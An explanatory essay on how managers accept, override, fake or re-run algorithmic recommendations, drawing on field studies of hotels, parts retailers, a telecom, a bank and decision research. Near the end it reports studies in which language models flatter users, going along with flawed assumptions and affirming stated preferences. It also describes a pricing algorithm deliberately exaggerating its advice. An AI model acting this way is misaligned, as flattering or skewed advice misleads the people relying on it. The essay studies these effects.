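Looking at a recommendation and setting a price by hand both take more effort on a busy day, which explains why managers copied large recommended changes more often than small ones. Managers noticed a small change only when they had time to spare, and then they also had time to work out their own price. They noticed a large change even on a busy day, when they only had time to accept it with one click. Garcia and colleagues estimate that setting a price by hand took about ten times as much effort as looking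 at the recommendation. In standard models of advice, by contrast, people grow more suspicious as a recommendation becomes more extreme.

### How much the recommendations exaggerated

More exaggeration brings more frequent price changes but makes the prices that managers copy less accurate. In the model, the company exaggerates until these two effects balance. Garcia and colleagues estimate λ at 0.83 for all the hotels together, so recommended price changes were exaggerated by a factor of 1.2. For example, the algorithm recommended a 12% price rise when its information pointed to 10%. The estimates for each hotel imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7, although the paper's introduction gives 1.05 to 1.5.

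When managers set prices themselves, they changed them by 0.72% for each 1% change recommended. If they did this only to correct for exaggeration in the recommendations, the exaggeration factor would be 1.39. The estimated factor is lower because managers tended to set prices by hand when their own knowledge contradicted the recommendation, and that knowledge also moved their prices away from it.

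The evidence for deliberate exaggeration is indirect. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred its bias from the managers' prices, assuming that the managers judged that bias correctly. A manager who gave too little weight to unexaggerated advice would also move her price only part of the way toward the recommendation. The estimates changed little when the researchers stopped assuming that the company chose the most profitable degree of exaggeration, but they still depended on the managers' beliefs being correct. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the bias directly would require a setting where the best choice can later be known.

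The recommendations were not systematically too high or too low. Managers copied increases and decreases equally often, about 94% of the time, so they do not seem to have suspected the company of pushing prices in one direction.

### What inaction cost and what automation might save

Garcia and colleagues estimated the cost of the managers' inaction by comparing three arrangements. In the first, the hotel never changes its prices. In the second, the manager receives recommendations and decides, as she did in reality. In the third, an algorithm that no longer exaggerates sets every price.

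The existing arrangement avoided only 1–3% of the loss a hotel would suffer if it never changed its prices, and less than 2% after subtracting the value of the manager's effort. Full automation would avoid 4–36%. These are shares of the loss from wrong prices, and the study does not convert them into revenue. For example, if never changing its prices cost a hotel a hypothetical 100,000 euros a year, a manager using the algorithm's recommendations would save it 1,000 to 3,000 euros, and the algorithm alone would save it 4,000 to 36,000.

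The range for automation is so wide because the algorithm knew much more about some hotels than others. In the model, the share of the loss that an honest algorithm avoids is

σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + σ_z²)

where each σ² is the variance of one part of the best price, a measure of how much it moves. At the hotel with the smallest gain, the algorithm knew about only 4% of the variation in the best price, and the manager could in principle have discovered the other 96%. Automation still came out ahead because she so rarely had the time to use what she knew.

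About 80% of the gain from automation came from changing prices more often, 10% from honest recommendations, and 10% from processing information without effort. The case for automation therefore depends little on whether the company exaggerated. At the hotel with the largest gain, an algorithm using exaggerated recommendations would have avoided about 33% of the loss, compared with 36% without the exaggeration.

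No hotel in the study handed its pricing to the algorithm, so these gains are simulated. The simulations also assume that the algorithm would have as much information after automation as before. Hotel managers regularly told the company about local demand, and they might have stopped doing so once they no longer set prices. In the model, the existing arrangement could outperform the algorithm when Garcia and colleagues made the effort of setting a price vary much more from day to day, provided that the managers knew enough. Managers then more often had moments when setting a price by hand took little effort.

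Some pricing companies offer a compromise in which the algorithm applies any price within an agreed range and needs approval only for prices outside it. The online fashion retailer Zalando goes further, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe. Its algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the results and can override them. If a Zalando manager is too busy to act, the algorithm's current price applies, rather than an old price as in the hotels.

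Garcia and colleagues offer two possible reasons hotels have not switched to automation. Managers may fear that an algorithm will make costly mistakes. The designers may also prefer to give advice, because the manager who makes the final decision usually takes the blame for a bad price.

### Merchants who could override the software

The hotels provide little evidence about the cost of active overrides, because their managers mostly accepted the advice or ignored it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment in which a retailer of replacement car parts tested overrides directly. A data-driven tool flagged parts that particular stores should stop carrying, and merchants, the staff who chose the product range, could override it. For each part, the retailer randomly assigned stores to follow either the tool's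 recommendation or the merchants' decision.

Zara's managers overrode the software more often when stock was selling slowly, so their records cannot show whether the overrides lowered revenue. In the car parts study, stores were randomly assigned to follow either the merchant or the software. The same part therefore appears in both groups, and a difference in profit is due to the override.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still increasing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. Suppose a part fits a car model that is only three years old. Few of these parts have failed, so past sales are low and the tool may recommend removing the part. A merchant who knows that many of these cars are on the road can expect demand to rise as they age. For a part that fits a twenty-year-old car,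 the tool has a long sales history, and a merchant who keeps the part may be relying on memories of when it sold better.

The 5.77% loss is therefore an average for this retailer's mix of products. A shop with more new products might lose less from overrides, or even gain. Limiting overrides to growing products would have kept the merchants' contribution there, which a complete ban would have lost.

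### A retailer whose managers overrode half the recommendations

Another study of a car-parts retailer looked at how often managers' overrides were right. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe their findings in the FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A predictive model recommends what each of several thousand stores should stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

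In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. The researchers counted a decision as right if the manager accepted a recommendation that needed no correction or changed a faulty one in the appropriate direction. By this standard, 53% of decisions were right. In about 10%, managers accepted a recommendation they might have improved, and in 38% they made an override they probably should not have made.

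These figures also show how often the overrides themselves were right. If 48% of decisions were overrides and 38% were mistaken overrides, only about 10% were good ones:

| Share of all decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode the model | about 10% | 38% |
| Manager accepted the recommendation | about 43% | 10% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. About four out of five overrides were wrong, and about four out of five acceptances were right. A manager who had accepted every recommendation would have been right in about 80% of cases instead of 53%. The 80% figure could be somewhat too high, because some mistaken overrides may have changed a faulty recommendation in the wrong direction, so accepting it would also have been wrong.

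These judgements of right and wrong are uncertain, because a store has no sales figures for a part it never stocked. The count also weights every decision equally, although one good override on an expensive part could be worth more than several bad ones on cheap parts. The parts-retailer experiment measured profit, so it is better evidence of what overrides cost. Both studies still suggest that people intervened too often.

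Choi and her colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about human judgement because the overrides improved decisions in some circumstances. When demand was volatile, managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in a part's chance of selling. Their knowledge was also more useful for new products, where the model had little history to learn from. Managers overrode the model more often in both cases, with the odds of an override 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with stable demand.

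These differences in odds are small, however. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for older parts, 10% higher odds would mean overriding about 50% for new ones. The same calculation gives about 49% for volatile demand. The managers seem to have had some sense of where their overrides could help, but they overrode recommendations almost as often in other cases.

Some overrides had more to do with pressure than with knowledge. The retailer also supplied independent stores, whose owners were more careful with cash than its own shops and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode recommendations equally often for both kinds of store, but only 7% of their overrides for company stores reduced the recommended stock, compared with 37% for independent stores. According to FM magazine, these reductions made decisions worse because managers often left out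 parts that would probably have sold. The researchers suggest arrangements such as consignment, where store owners have less reason to resist stocking a part because they pay for it only after a customer buys it.

### When private knowledge justifies an override

An approver's private knowledge is a reason to override only if the system has not already taken it into account. The hotel algorithm already used public holidays and local events, so a manager who raised the recommended price because of a holiday would have counted the holiday twice. The chef's absence was a better reason, because the algorithm had no data on it. Even then, she should start from the recommendation and adjust it for the missing fact, as the manager in the model does when she adds *y* and *z* to the corrected recommendation. If she discarded the recommendation and started again, she would lose any information that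 the algorithm had and she lacked.

New information also has to be reliable enough to outweigh the recommendation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is right about 80% of the mature parts it recommends removing, and that a merchant's judgement is right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the odds that the model is right are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1. The model is therefore right in 73% of disagreements, and the merchant should accept its recommendation. For a new part, the model might be right only 55% of the time and the merchant 65%. The odds are then (0.55/0.45) × (0.35/0.65), or about 0.66 to 1, so the merchant is right in 60% of disagreements and should override. To justify an override, she needs to be more accurate than the model on that kind of part, regardless of her average accuracy.

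Researchers disagree about whether high uncertainty favours human judgement. In the stocking study, managers were most useful when demand was volatile. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found nearly the opposite in a field experiment with demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. Human adjustments improved the forecasts most when the period ahead was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the period was short and uncertainty was high.

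The two studies covered different tasks, but their results may also differ because the uncertainty came from different sources. Demand for a part can be volatile because a large garage is about to open nearby, and a manager can find that out. If sales vary from week to week by chance, nobody can predict the variation, and a manager who reacts to it, or acts on a feeling that next week will be unusual, only adds errors. AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy association that published a summary of the stocking study, likewise stresses that how much intervening helps depends on whether analysts can obtain varied information that the model cannot capture.

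When a manager claims to know something the system doesn't, the organisation can test the claim by asking for the reason before the outcome is known and then comparing results across many similar overrides. It can also check the direction of the overrides, because genuine local knowledge should lead managers to raise some recommendations and lower others, unless the system has a consistent bias. If managers lower one group's recommendations much more often than another's, and that group already wanted less stock, the organisation should suspect pressure.

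Finally, the knowledge has to be worth the effort of using it. In the earlier example, a fact that moves the best price of a room by 8 euros is worth 3.20 euros, less than the 5 euros of effort it takes to change the price. If the same fact applies to 40 prices, correcting them all is worth 128 euros, but typing in each one separately would take 200 euros' worth of effort, so the manager would still do nothing. She would gain if she could enter the fact once and have the system adjust all 40 prices.

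## Telecom account managers who pretended to use a sales model

Account managers at a large telecom company claimed to use a sales model but kept working without it. The car-parts merchants, by contrast, overrode recommendations openly, so their employer could compare their choices with the software's. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2020), a two-year study of the telecom company's sales department, found that the account managers' pretence helped persuade management to adopt the model fully, and that they eventually lost their jobs as a result.

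### From personal contact to predicted needs

The company had about 100 account managers who sold to other businesses. For years they had taken customers to lunch and sporting events and kept track of their families, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary from the lead author's university. An account manager who has lunch with a customer every month might hear about a planned second office long before the customer orders phone lines for it.

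Data scientists then introduced algorithms that predicted customers' needs from large sets of historical data. The account managers were supposed to use these predictions to find sales opportunities. The data scientists had compiled the data themselves but did not know how selling worked.

*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) describes a similar clash in a telecom sales department, possibly the same one. Account managers and data scientists had such different views about what information mattered that they could not combine their ways of working.

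The account managers said they were using the model to find opportunities, but they kept selling through their contacts. Stella Pachidi, the study's lead author, thinks people often play along with a new system because they have no time to question it or don't want to look like bad colleagues. Some also hope it will quietly disappear.

The data scientists responded by hiding how little the account managers used the model and telling management that the new approach was a great success. Management adopted it fully, and the account managers became redundant. Pachidi and her colleagues call this outcome an "empirical surprise", because researchers had generally thought that pretending to comply lets people keep their own ways of working.

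### How each pretence strengthened the other

Pachidi and colleagues call the account managers' pretence symbolic conformity. The data scientists presented only the positive side of the new technology, which the researchers call symbolic advocacy. Feldman and March had described managers who display analysis to look competent, but in this case two groups with opposing interests both made the model look successful.

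By pretending to use the model, the account managers allowed the data scientists to tell management that it was working well in the sales department. These success stories then encouraged more pretence, probably because nobody wanted to be the one person who could not make a successful tool work. Management heard the same story from both groups, which must have made it more believable. But the account managers would have claimed to use the model whether or not it worked, so their claims were no evidence of its quality.

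Pretended use can also distort sales figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model suggests 50 customers to an account manager. He ignores the list and sells to 20 customers he knows well, 12 of whom happen to be on it. If he records those 12 sales as the model's leads, it will look to management as if 24% of the model's suggestions led to a sale, even though the model contributed to none of them.

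Pachidi and colleagues explain the outcome as a change in the department's "regime of knowing", the shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how people should find it out, and who has the authority to decide both. In the old regime, account managers needed a deep understanding of each customer, which they got through personal contact. In the new one, the valuable knowledge was the model's predictions, drawn from large datasets.

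This idea helps to explain why the pretence was so damaging. The account managers could ignore any single prediction without consequences, but they had to defend the belief that personal contact was the best way to understand a customer. An account manager who told his superiors that the model had identified a sale could not easily argue later that the sale came from a ten-year friendship.

### What the telecom study can establish

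The researchers discovered the pretence because they spent two years in the field, where they could compare what people said with what they did. A survey would probably have recorded widespread use of the model, since the account managers told management they were using it. The study is therefore good evidence that symbolic conformity can help bring about the change that people are trying to avoid, and it describes how this can happen. It covers only one department of one company, so it cannot show how often this happens.

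It is also hard to know what would have happened if the account managers had refused openly. Pachidi says that they "harmed themselves", but there was no second department to compare them with, where account managers refused and kept their jobs. Management may have wanted a cheaper sales force from the start and might have dismissed open opponents sooner.

Managers can also keep believing in an algorithm without encouragement from its developers. ETHOS Lab's *Businesses oblivious to their need for ethnographic enquiry* is an ethnographer's account of an organisation where data scientists insisted that a machine-learning algorithm was "just software". The project manager had never believed the original estimate of what it would earn, and said the results were nowhere near it. Middle managers wondered whether excitement about the project had improved performance more than the algorithm had.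 Top management still believed in the algorithm. Management might therefore overestimate a system for reasons other than symbolic advocacy, and the telecom company's management might have adopted the model even after a more honest report.

The study offers no evidence that either the model or the account managers' lunches and sporting events sold more than the other. Pachidi and colleagues warn against "luring management to perform radical changes without any real evidence" that the new methods are better. The account managers had an interest in believing that their relationships mattered, just as the data scientists had an interest in the model.

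The company could have tested the model by withholding its suggestions for randomly chosen customers and comparing sales. In the invented example, customers with and without suggestions would have bought equally often. But that result would show only that the model had no effect while the account managers ignored it. To find out whether its predictions were any good, the company would also have needed some account managers who really followed its suggestions.

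### A pharmaceutical firm that compared sales

Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, report a field experiment that did compare sales with and without an AI system, at a multinational pharmaceutical firm whose salespeople arrange meetings with doctors and other decision-makers. According to Global HR Community's *Three Things to Know About Implementing Workplace AI Tools*, the system recommended sales targets and objectives, and the study followed 72 sales experts in 12 business units and ended in 2017.

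One group worked as usual, without the system. The other two groups used the same AI tool. For one of them, the researchers tailored the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each person's cognitive style, or preferred way of thinking and working. They classed people as "adaptors", who prefer to improve things within established rules, or "innovators", who prefer to change the rules. Both terms come from the work of the psychologist Michael Kirton. The third group received a standard version of these arrangements.

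Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, a summary from the lead author's school, gives the results:

| Group | Meetings booked | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored use of the AI tool | 40% more | 16% more |
| Standard use of the AI tool | 20% fewer | 20% less |

If these percentages are relative to the control group, as the design suggests, people given tailored conditions sold 45% more than those given standard conditions (1.16 ÷ 0.80 = 1.45). The same software could therefore look like a success or a failure depending on how the firm introduced it.

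Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that the standard version left people unsure about their roles or caught between conflicting demands. One participant called it a "super tool" but felt "in prison" because they could no longer work freely. People in this group tended to use the tool less. Krakowski and colleagues also analysed how often people logged in and concluded that tailoring the tool improved sales partly by changing how people used it.

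The login analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of sales. Salespeople chose how often to log in, so some might have given up on the tool because their sales were already poor. Low use also cannot fully explain the standard group's results. If people in that group had ignored the tool and worked as before, they should have sold about as much as the control group. They sold less, so the new procedures or incentives probably did some harm of their own.

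The school's title is somewhat misleading, because the researchers adapted the working conditions and kept the same AI tool. No group received tailored training and incentives without the tool, so part of the 16% gain may have come from the training and incentives alone. The groups were also small, with 24 people in each if the researchers divided them equally, so a few unusually good or bad salespeople could have affected the size of the results.

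The pharmaceutical firm's experiment suggests that account managers can have good reasons to avoid a sales model, because a system that doesn't suit their way of working may reduce their sales even if its recommendations are sensible. The firm could discover this because it had a control group and login records. Management at the telecom company didn't learn that its model was barely used, because the account managers pretended to use it and the data scientists kept quiet.

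### Employees who hid or displayed AI outputs

The telecom account managers credited a model with their own work. Loan consultants at a large German bank did the reverse, presenting an AI system's decisions as if they were based on their own expertise. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares the bank with a plant-seed company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm, using three separate field studies that each included interviews and observation.

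The employees in these cases could not easily overrule the AI, so they were not approvers. They still had to explain its decisions to customers or colleagues, which meant deciding how much of its output to show.

The bank's management handed loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. A consultant entered the customer's data and clicked a button, and the tool approved or rejected the loan. After a rejection, it produced a page of reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One described an applicant with an above-average income and no debts whom the tool had rejected for an "unstable financial situation".

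Consultants feared that customers would see no point in visiting a branch if a computer made the decision. They kept the screen turned away from customers and gave their own reasons, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call masking. One consultant found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency market for a new income threshold, since the customer could not know otherwise.

In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. Invented reasons can harm customers, who may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist and never learn what counted against them. Consultants saw little of this harm because most customers applied for a loan only once in several years, and those who doubted the explanation could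 try another bank without complaining.

Seed sorters at the biotechnology company began in the same way. They had judged seeds by sight and touch until the company introduced machines that applied machine learning to X-ray and other images. The machines sorted each seed immediately, so nobody could reverse a decision. When supply chain managers asked why a machine had rejected part of a batch, sorters named a familiar defect such as colour, even when they did not know the real reason.

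This stopped working because the supply chain managers kept asking more questions. They needed to know exactly what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The sorters studied the images and graphs and learned to connect some patterns with late or uneven growth. They explained these patterns to the managers at weekly meetings, and ran small studies comparing features in the images with results in the field. Mayer and colleagues call this enhancing, because the sorters added new knowledge to the AI's output. The managers came to rely on the explanations, and even used them to reject complaints from buyers.

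The recruiters' problem was that senior managers thought they understood their departments better than recruiters did, and often complained about the candidates they were sent. The company judged recruiters partly by how many of their candidates passed these managers' interviews. In 2018 it introduced an AI tool that selected candidates by predicting their suitability from personality traits. Recruiters welcomed the scores as objective evidence and put them in their presentations, a practice Mayer and colleagues call showcasing.

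The managers were impressed at first, but soon asked what the numbers meant. One wanted to know whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. Recruiters then spent four months designing a new report with the developers. They wrote descriptions of the scores, chose which high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with, and added suggested interview questions. Mayer and colleagues call this calibrating. The report looked like a neutral product of the AI, although the recruiters' judgements had shaped it.

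Managers began to use the scores in their arguments. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but still wanted to hire her, citing her intelligence and her AI score, which was the highest of all the candidates. The score may have changed the manager's mind or just supported a choice the manager had already made.

Mayer and colleagues explain the differences between the three groups by their relationship with the people they answered to:

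| Employees | Answered to | Was their expertise valued? | Regular contact? | First practice | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Bank customers | Yes | No | Masking | Masking |
| Seed sorters | Supply chain managers | Yes | Yes | Masking | Enhancing |
| Recruiters | Senior managers | Often doubted | Yes | Showcasing | Calibrating |

On this account, employees hide the AI's part in a decision when others respect their expertise, because the AI threatens that expertise. They reveal its part when others doubt them and they need the AI's authority. Through regular contact, they then learn when their explanations are not good enough.

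The explanation fits all three cases, but each combination of circumstances appears only once, and the cases differ in other ways. For example, a bank customer can go to a competitor, while a supply chain manager has to work with the company's own seed sorters. No case involved a group whose expertise people doubted and who met those people only once, so that combination is untested.

The study measures whether people accepted the explanations, not whether the explanations were true or the AI's decisions were good. The seed sorters at least compared some of their interpretations with results in the field. A better-designed recruitment report could make senior managers more confident in a poor selection.

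The explanation also partly accounts for the telecom case, although the account managers had two audiences. They had good reason to keep giving customers personal attention, which customers valued, and they claimed to use the model because management wanted to see it in use.

### Middle managers who feign success with AI

Managers have described similar pretence with newer AI tools. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on conversations with 50 middle managers over eight months, beginning in spring 2025. Some had written an error-free draft themselves and pretended it came from an AI tool that had failed to produce a usable one. Some also felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI.

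Enriquez, a sociologist, attributes this to a weak job market and to executives who expect enthusiasm about AI. Managers who fear for their jobs complain less and try to show they can use the tools. She also cites a survey, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which executives rated generative AI's effectiveness much higher than workers did. Feigned success could help explain that gap, but executives may also use AI for different tasks.

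The article is an opinion piece and does not count how many of the 50 managers faked success. AI tools have improved quickly since the interviews began, so some of the failures may no longer occur. The interviews still show why the telecom company's problem could recur. An executive who receives a good draft and believes AI wrote it has a reason to expand the tool's use and perhaps employ fewer people who write drafts.

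These managers are often watched more closely than the telecom account managers were. Enriquez reports that senior leaders can track how actively their teams use AI, and that managers feel pressure to show they use it every day. But a manager can open the tool, ask for a draft, discard it and write her own, and the company will still record this as active use. To find out whether the tool helped, an executive would need to compare its draft with the final version, and the manager would need to be able to admit that the draft was useless without risking her job.

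## Running the analysis again instead of deciding

A manager can delay responding to an AI recommendation by re-running the analysis, perhaps with a reworded question or a second system. Managers did the same with consultants and staff analysts long before language models. Ann Langley, a management researcher, studied why organisations order analysis and why they sometimes order too much. She had worked as an analyst herself, at the food company Mars and as a consultant on health systems, according to HSTalks' biography *Prof. Ann Langley*.

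### What analysis was for in three organisations

Langley's 1989 study in *Administrative Science Quarterly* examined how three organisations used formal analysis, or the systematic study of an issue. She looked at who started, carried out and received each analysis, and at the relationships between these people. She found four main groups of purposes: information, communication, direction and control, and symbolism.

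When a firm is thinking about building a warehouse, the operations director may order a study because she doesn't know whether the warehouse would pay, which is the information purpose. Or she may already have decided and want a document to persuade the finance director. The chief executive may ask her for the study so that she works on the problem and he can check her reasoning. Or the board may announce a study to show customers that it takes late deliveries seriously. Only the first purpose requires anyone to be unsure about the warehouse.

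Langley concluded that formal analysis and social interaction are inseparable, and that organisations with different structures may use analysis in different ways. The three organisations Langley studied are too few to show how common each purpose is elsewhere.

Langley (1991), in *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, suggested that a greater need for social interaction may itself create a greater need for analysis, whereas researchers had often taken heavy use of analysis as a sign that an organisation decides rationally and with little politics. If four directors have to agree on building a warehouse, each has a reason to order a report that an owner deciding alone wouldn't need. Too much or too little analysis may therefore come mainly from the structure of the decision and only secondarily from the personal style of the people involved. If so, telling an indecisive manager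 to trust her instincts won't help much while the four directors still disagree.

### Paralysis by analysis

Langley wrote about the problem for managers in 1995, in *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Managers who retreat into numbers and reports suffer paralysis by analysis, while those who make arbitrary decisions without systematic study risk extinction by instinct. The article opens with the businessman Ross Perot's complaint that the first response to a snake at General Motors was to "go hire a consultant on snakes". He said the company would then form a committee, discuss the snake for a couple of years, and most likely do nothing.

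There is a good case for analysis, because people who rely on unaided judgement give too much weight to recent or vivid events and underestimate chance. Langley contrasts this with Tom Peters and Robert Waterman's argument, in a best-selling management book, that analysis is biased towards negative answers, discourages experiments and can't deal with values that nobody can quantify.

Langley's data suggested that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, sometimes with little effect on the decision. She acknowledges in MIT Sloan Management Review that this is controversial, since other researchers had argued that analysis is more applicable where there is little conflict or uncertainty. Both claims could be true, in which case organisations would produce the most analysis where it helps least.

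More analysis does not always slow a decision. Eisenhardt (1989) found that the fastest executive teams in her study of microcomputer firms used more information than the slow ones, although earlier researchers had expected thorough analysis, wide participation and conflict to slow decisions down. Barker, Mueller and Mone (2007) note that some research links rational decision processes to better performance and some to worse, and they attribute part of the conflict to vague definitions and differing methods. Simply counting reports does not distinguish a study that resolved a doubt from one that postponed a vote.

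It can also be hard to tell whether a manager is re-running an analysis instead of deciding. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) defines a decision as a commitment to action and argues that for many decisions it is hard to say when or where they were made. If the operations director has already told a builder to reserve a crew, she has arguably committed the firm to the warehouse, even though she is still ordering forecasts.

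### Four motives for asking again

A manager may re-run an analysis because she is really uncertain. Perhaps the forecast left out a large new customer, and the new run will include it. Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the question. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, give the example of a manager who wants to repeat the successful strategy from "the economic crisis", which could mean 2008 or 2020. If she runs this question ten times, she may get some answers about each crisis, and averaging them won't help, so she needs to name the year. In their test of four language models on 30 business scenarios, clarifying such ambiguities improved the advice at every level of management, with the largest gain in how well it respected the manager's constraints.

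Another motive for rerunning an analysis is to delay the decision. During the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, advised saboteurs to stall organisations from the inside by enlarging committees, urging caution and trying to reopen matters decided at the last meeting. Nesta, the British innovation foundation, considers calls for more analysis, data and scenarios the most common modern equivalent, though it admits they are often sensible. That makes them effective for stalling, since few colleagues want to argue against being careful.

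She may also want protection from blame, the incentive Feldman and March described. If the warehouse fails, she can show she checked the forecast five times. Or she may dislike the answer and hope another run will produce a better one.

One way to separate these motives is to ask the manager, before the next run, which result would change her decision. If she is uncertain, she can name one. If she wants protection from blame, no result will change her decision, because she only needs more analysis on file. If she is stalling, she will respond to every result with another question. If she is hoping for a particular answer, she will accept a favourable result at once and find fault with an unfavourable one. The test is imperfect because a manager can have several motives at once and may not recognise them.

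A staff analyst used to need weeks for a study, and if the operations director asked for the same one a third time, the analyst would probably have wanted to know why. With a language model, she can run the analysis on her own within minutes, and nobody else needs to know how often she has done so.

Quicker analysis probably affects each motive differently. A two-minute run is a poor excuse for a month's delay, so a manager who wants to stall has to add a review of the results or a meeting about them. The analysis may also give her less cover, because colleagues who know that anyone can produce fifty pages in an afternoon have less reason to see them as a sign of care. But she can find a welcome answer much more easily, since she can delete the runs she doesn't like.

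### Why ten runs may add little to one

An honest manager might run a forecast ten times and average the results, expecting the errors to cancel. How far they cancel depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each run has an error with variance σ² (a measure of its typical size, squared), and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*. The average of *k* runs then has the variance

(1/*k*²) × [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ²] = σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

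The first term in the brackets on the right, *r*, is the share of the variance that all the runs have in common, which averaging can't reduce. The second term is the part specific to each run, which shrinks as *k* grows. The table gives the share of the original variance left after averaging.

| Runs averaged | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
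| 5 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten runs removes only 18% of the variance, and averaging a thousand would remove about 20%. High correlations are plausible when the same model is rerun on the same data, because a mistake in the data or in the model's assumptions affects every run. Adding an equally accurate second source with a correlation of only 0.3 to the first would remove 35%, nearly twice as much as nine more runs of the original model.

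Repeated runs can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the forecast of the warehouse's annual savings is typically wrong by 100,000 euros and *r* is 0.8, ten forecasts will typically lie only about 45,000 euros from the expected result for that data and model. The manager sees this spread but not the error the forecasts share. If she treats them as independent, she will calculate that their average is accurate to within about 14,000 euros, when it is typically wrong by about 91,000.

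People respond to this kind of agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) ran two online studies, with 348 participants in total, in which crowdworkers got advice from panels of AI systems. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They made an initial prediction, read the advice and then made a final one. In the first study, the panel had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the test cases, with an explanation written by a language model.

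Participants with a small panel of advisers were more accurate than those with one, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. Participants over-relied on the advisers when nearly all of them agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused participants and made their reliance less appropriate.

If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. Majority votes in the experiment could not be that accurate, because all the advisers learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some mistakes. The lack of improvement beyond three advisers may be due partly to these shared mistakes and partly to how participants handled the extra advice. Participants saw a fixed number of opinions, whereas a manager who re-runs an analysis chooses when to stop.

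### Asking until the answer is "go"

A manager who stops at the first answer she likes can get almost any project approved. If each run recommends "go" with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one "go" in five runs is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Ten runs would raise it to 97%.

Suppose half of all projects are sound, and a model recommends "go" in 70% of runs for sound projects and 30% of runs for unsound ones. A director who sees a "go" from a single run can be 70% confident that the project is sound. If he knows that the manager was prepared to run the model up to five times and show him the first "go", he should be only 55% confident, because 99.8% of sound projects and 83% of unsound ones would get a "go" within five runs. If he also knows that the first "go" came on the fifth run, his confidence should fall to about 7%, even though the page he is reading would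 be the same in all three cases.

Rerunning the analysis is less likely to produce a "go" when the answers are correlated. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, five runs would produce a "go" in only 30% of cases, the same as one run. But the manager can change the question, for example by mentioning that the board is keen on the warehouse. Language models tend to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. If her hint raised the chance of a "go" from 0.3 to 0.6, two independent runs would produce at least one "go" about as often as five did before.

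Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic for sycophancy by giving them flawed instructions from a manager. Some challenged the false assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. All four models now have successors. The experiment measured the quality of the models' replies, so it can't show how managers would have acted on them.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed decisions in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest chose without a discussion. Those who had a discussion stated a preference beforehand. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

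The chatbot affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never challenged anyone outright, and humans did so in only 3% of conversations. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model had accommodated the users' views. A manager who asks again in the same conversation, after revealing what she wants, may therefore get an answer that repeats her own opinion. She would learn more by starting a new conversation without saying what she wants.

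Participants rated the chatbot's advice much more highly than human advice. On trustworthiness, persuasiveness and quality, the gap was around 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Yet average donations did not differ significantly:

| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From the chatbot | £25.80 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

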